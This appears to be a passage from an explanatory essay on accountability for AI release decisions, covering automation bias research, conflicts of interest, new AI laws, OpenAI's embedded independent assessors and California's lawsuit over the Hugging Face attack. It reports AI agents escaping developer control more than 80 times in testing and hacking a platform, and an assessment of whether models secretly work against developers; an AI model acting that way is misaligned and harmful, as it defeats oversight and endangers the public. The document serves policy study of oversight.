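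Suppose a log shows that staff changed 20 ratings in a year after seeing the results, and 18 of the changes turned a block into a pass. That would justify having someone rate the 18 faults again without knowing the outcome. It would not prove dishonesty, since people mostly recheck results that cause them trouble, and some of those results are wrong. Staff could also agree on a convenient rating before anyone enters it, so a log without suspicious changes is only weak evidence that nobody chose ratings to get the result they wanted.

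### Separating the raters from those who gain

The engineer who changed the severity rating from 4 to 3 probably works for the product manager, or at least hopes to work with him again. The insurer could have her describe the fault and let the complaints team rate its severity. The complaints staff have spoken to customers whose homes flooded and who had no cover, so they know more about the harm, and a late launch doesn't hurt them.

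An accounting case shows how pay can create a conflict of interest for a reviewer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* describes how investors in Phar-Mor, an American retailer whose chief executive went to prison for his part in a fraud, successfully sued its auditors, Coopers & Lybrand. The investors claimed that the partner in charge of the audit had been "hungry for business" because the firm had passed him over for extra profit-sharing when he failed to sell enough of its services. That is one side's account of his motives, but the firm was paying him to sell to people whose accounts he was supposed to doubt.

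People who are separate from the work may not understand it well enough to judge it. A complaints officer can judge how badly a wrong promise would hurt a customer, but not whether a model could help someone attack a computer network. The people best able to rate a frontier model often work for its developer and may gain from its launch, as in Anthropic's staff surveys.

A company can reduce the conflict without removing it. It can make sure that the bonuses of the people who rate faults don't depend on launch dates, have those people report to someone other than the product manager, and pay outside evaluators the same amount whatever they find. It should also forbid the product team from switching raters after a rating it dislikes. At the insurer, the product manager could still argue that a false promise of flood cover deserves a 3, but he would have to persuade the complaints team.

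## Who answers for a release when an aid was used

Suppose he persuades them and the insurer releases the assistant. It tells a customer that her policy covers a flooded basement when it doesn't, and she spends £9,000 on repairs before anyone corrects the mistake. People will ask who is accountable, but being accountable can mean having to explain a decision, having been responsible for it, or bearing the consequences.

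At the insurer, each of these could fall on a different person. The release manager can explain the decision because she kept the forms. The head of claims was responsible for it because she had the authority to refuse. If the company wants to make an example of someone, the complaints officer who gave the fault a 3 may face the consequences.

The customer's claim is probably the easiest question of responsibility to settle. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim from a man who had been wrongly told by Air Canada's chatbot that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, but it did not decide who inside the airline should have caught the fault.

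Decision aids make it easier to explain a release. With a dated checklist, a saved test run and a log of waivers, staff can show what they knew and who approved what, instead of reconstructing it from memory. But aids can also make it harder to say who was responsible, because everyone involved can truthfully point to someone or something else. The head of claims can say that the dashboard was green. Its designers can say that they only display the tests that engineers run, and the engineers can say that the risk team chose the weights. The risk team can say that the head of claims makes the decision.

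### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She borrowed the phrase "many hands" from political theory, where it refers to decisions that pass through so many officials that none seems answerable. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Its software had errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware locks that protected patients on earlier machines, and the manufacturer's staff had tested the machine poorly and been slow to believe reports of injuries.

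Nissenbaum argued that several people can be responsible for the same harm, and that sharing the work doesn't make each person's blame negligible. She also warned against blaming the computer in place of people, and wanted to keep accountability separate from liability, the duty to compensate victims. A company can compensate a customer without ever working out what its staff did wrong.

Dividing the work is often sensible because few people understand both virology and network security, so specialist teams probably do better tests. In April 2025, OpenAI told the newsletter Obsolete that it had spread its preparedness work over several teams and brought all governance under its Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). But if a safeguard failed, an outsider who asked who had judged it adequate could be pointed to the team that tested it, the group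 that recommended release and the leaders who approved it.

One legal response is to try to hold the chief executive personally responsible. In a lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General alleges that Sam Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of the product in Florida. Florida still has to prove this, but if a court accepted it, a chief executive could not easily blame a committee for a release decision.

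### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a decision, blame may fall on nobody or on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the people who operate automated systems to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they are blamed for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and its makers.

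A crash in Arizona fits her description. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak safety practices, including poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that nearly always works.

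The last person to sign a release form could be in the same position. At the hospital that Facey and colleagues studied, nurses ticked boxes for debriefings that surgeons didn't hold. If a patient had come to harm, the form would have shown the nurse's tick. A company can reduce this risk by asking what each signer could see, how long she had, and whether she could have refused. If she couldn't have refused, her signature should cover only her own part of the work, and someone with the power to stop the release should sign for the decision.

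### Whether having to answer makes people more careful

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of an automated aid, using a flight simulation with an unreliable aid like the one in their earlier experiment. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Students accountable for other parts of the job, such as responding quickly, did not show the same benefit. A release manager accountable for the launch date is more like the students accountable for speed.

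In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. However, pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The study had only 25 pilots, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that another signature line will change how an experienced reviewer works.

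In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the wider research and found that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions, which the insurer could easily fail to meet.

| Condition for more careful thinking | How the insurer could fail to meet it |
|---|---|
| People know before they form a view that they will have to justify it | The board asks for reasons only after the launch |
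| They don't know what their audience wants to hear | Everyone knows that the chief executive wants to launch on Monday |
| The audience cares about accuracy and about how they reached their view | The board asks only whether the gate was green |
| The audience is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask | Nobody on the board knows what the tests cover |

People tend to move towards what they know their audience wants, and they tend to defend a decision they have already made if they have to justify it. A head of claims who must explain a launch after it goes wrong will probably look for reasons why it was sensible, and she will find many in the records of passed tests.

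Accountability can even make a bias worse. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) found that people who had to justify their predictions used more of the information they received, including information irrelevant to the question. An accountable reviewer may therefore read all eleven rows of the dashboard and worry less about a bad result because nine irrelevant ones are good.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

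Companies can hold reviewers accountable for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). In early experiments, process accountability worked better. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that people who expected to explain their method made better calibrated judgements, meaning their stated probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. Outcome accountability did not improve calibration.

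De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability helped when people could weigh each piece of evidence separately, but not when its meaning depended on the other pieces. In release decisions, the meaning of one result often depends on others. For example, a slightly worse refusal rate may be harmless in a model that can't use a computer but serious in one that can.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer test, a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and the gap grew over time, but those accountable for process shared more useful knowledge. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those accountable for outcomes alone.

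Feedback probably explains the difference. The forecasters learned the results of many questions, so they could tell which of their habits worked. The insurer's engineers could do the same with their small updates, but a committee that reviews a few frontier models a year could not.

Judging people only by outcomes can also be unfair. In Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse when the patient died than when the patient lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both cases. Similarly, a reviewer who released a good model and was unlucky could be judged more harshly than one who released a bad model and was lucky.

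Process accountability also has a weakness, because people can satisfy it on paper. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, asks whether red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, examines its risks or mainly fulfils "externally imposed accountability rituals". The surgical teams that reported near-perfect use of a checklist are a reason to take the question seriously. Reviewers would find it harder to give a rote answer if asked what they looked for, what they found and what would have changed their minds than if asked whether they completed the form.

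### How outsiders judge an override

Reviewers also have to think about people outside the company, who may learn of a decision only after it has done harm. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002), in *The Effects of Decision-Aid Use and Reliability on Jurors' Evaluations of Auditor Liability*, asked mock jurors about auditors who had a decision aid and missed a fraud. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held auditors who had overridden it more responsible than those who had followed it and could point to it.

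Using an aid can harm a professional's reputation even when nothing goes wrong. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (2007), Arkes, Shaffer and Medow had people read about a doctor examining, for example, an injured ankle. Both students and waiting-room patients rated the doctor's diagnostic ability highest when he used no aid. Medical students also rated him lower when he used an aid, whether he followed its advice or defied it.

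The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. The patients judged how able a doctor was, perhaps thinking that a good one shouldn't need help. The jurors knew that an aid existed and that the auditors had missed a fraud, so they could easily imagine how following good advice might have prevented the mistake. An employee who has to explain a poor release is in the auditors' position, because the question is whether following the aid might have prevented it.

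Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, examined separately how following an AI's advice and following normal practice affect people's judgement of a doctor. About 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor choosing a drug dose for a patient with cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended the standard dose, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice and giving the standard dose did not protect the doctor in the same way.

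Going against an aid was not clearly safer, even when the doctor followed normal practice. But participants responded individually to short written cases, while real jurors hear expert witnesses, argue with each other and follow a judge's instructions. AI developers also have few settled standards for releases, so what a jury would consider normal is less clear than in medicine.

### When following the aid protects the reviewer

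These attitudes can give reviewers a reason to follow an aid that they think is wrong. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a model has a serious fault, F the loss from a false release and H the loss from a false hold. Holding the model has the lower expected loss when:

p × F > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as p > H / (F + H). The losses below are invented. The last two rows assume that people blame the reviewer less for a mistake if the dashboard supported her.

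| Whose losses | False release (F) | False hold (H) | Holding is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's and its customers' | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| The reviewer's, with a green dashboard | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| The reviewer's, with a red dashboard | 20 | 0.5 | 2% |

If the head of claims spends an hour with the model and estimates a 20% chance of a serious fault, she should hold it. But if the dashboard is green, she protects herself better by releasing it. If the dashboard is red, she has the opposite incentive and would hold a model with a 5% chance of a fault, even though releasing it is better for everyone else.

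The head of claims in this example has looked and reached a good view, but she still has a reason to keep it to herself. This differs from automation bias, in which people follow an aid because they have stopped looking, so training her to notice the dashboard's mistakes won't remove that reason. The insurer would have to judge her afterwards on the reasons she wrote down at the time, and ask her for reasons whether or not she agrees with a green result. "The dashboard was green" would then no longer be a complete answer. The insurer can promise to do this in its own disciplinary decisions, but it can't promise that a jury will.

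### What the law requires of a release decision

The main new laws on advanced AI would not cover the insurer's update, because they apply only to developers of the most powerful models. They mostly require those developers to explain their decisions, and leave the decisions to them.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to a rule about the release decision. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to going ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. Systemic risks include help with biological weapons and loss of control over the model. These companies must also give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, when that reasoning would no longer hold, how they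 decided to proceed, and whether outsiders' views informed the decision. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of those assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

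Under SB 53, a company writes its own standard and is then bound by it. If its framework lets leaders overrule their safety advisers, they can do so without breaking the law. A demanding framework therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to write vaguely. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protects certain employees who report dangers.

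New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California's approach, though it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

| Rule | Main duty before or at release | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
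|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and report how the company decided | The developer, with the AI Office able to question it |
| California's SB 53 | Follow a published framework, and publish a summary of the risk assessments | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | The developer |

Illinois's audit law supplements developers' own accounts with outside audits. Auditors can settle questions such as whether the advisory group met, whether it saw the failed test and whether anyone recorded a waiver. They would find it much harder to judge whether the threshold was right. The industry body Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote that few organisations could carry out rigorous assessments of frontier models, and that the lack of technical standards could make their research designs inconsistent. Two competent auditors could therefore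 reach different conclusions about the same release. Members of Congress are also debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, Altman promised to go further by having independent evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro, the company linked the plan to the White House accord it signed in September, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls. The table is based on the terms as the newsletter thezvi quotes and describes them.

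| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
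| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Several of Apollo's terms are better than critics might expect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and readers would at least know that there was a gap.

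Critics object mostly to the limits on whom the assessors can talk to and what they can read. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That might deter an employee with doubts about a release from contacting them.

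Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. He knows the subject because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but he has a dispute with the company.

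OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list and can get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has secrets to protect, since a leaked model or a leaked list of weaknesses in its safeguards could do harm.

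The critics are right that employees have more access than this. An employee can usually ask a colleague a question without needing permission, and can read what people wrote before they knew an outsider would see it. METR can look for misbehaviour in a training run without reading Slack, so the limits matter most for questions about how people made a decision, such as whether someone warned against a release and what happened to the warning.

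None of the assessments in this phase addresses that kind of question. As thezvi points out, they don't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A second assessment by Transluce, which Transluce and OpenAI hope to begin in early 2027, comes closest. It would include information on how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions, which could show whether a failed test ever stopped a release.

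Assessors also need enough time, or they may end up relying on aids themselves. According to Mother Jones, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI in total and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

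On the day of that announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading and endangering the public. OpenAI disputes the accusations, and no court has ruled on them.

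The state is relying on two broad laws that were not written for AI. It alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by the community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later, so the state doesn't have to solve the problem of many hands before it sues.

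Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the state's figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the incidents, but the figures don't show how serious the rest were.

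The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). A spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

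The Hugging Face attack came out of OpenAI's own testing, not a product that customers were using. In the California Department of Justice's statement about its subpoena, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Bonta said that developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service". If a court agrees, a gate that controls only the public launch will not protect a company.

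Much could depend on what OpenAI knew. The attorney general's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) had reported in September that two employees emailed warnings to executives months earlier. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time.

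Records like these help outsiders establish who was responsible, but that gives a company a reason to keep fewer of them. A written capability report or dissent can help leaders make a better decision, but it can also help a plaintiff show later that those leaders were warned. A cautious lawyer might therefore suggest that staff raise doubts by telephone rather than in writing. California already alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Courts could weaken the incentive to avoid records by treating a missing record as a failure in itself, and by giving credit to a company that wrote down a doubt and acted on it.

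The penalties are hard to predict because they depend on how a court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together, which is trivial for OpenAI. Courts can instead count each person whom a company misled, and if that were a million people, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

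A court order could matter more than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of AI agents. He added that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side has to hand over evidence to the other. Unless the two sides settle first, that evidence might include the test results, approvals and warnings that the embedded assessors have no right to see.
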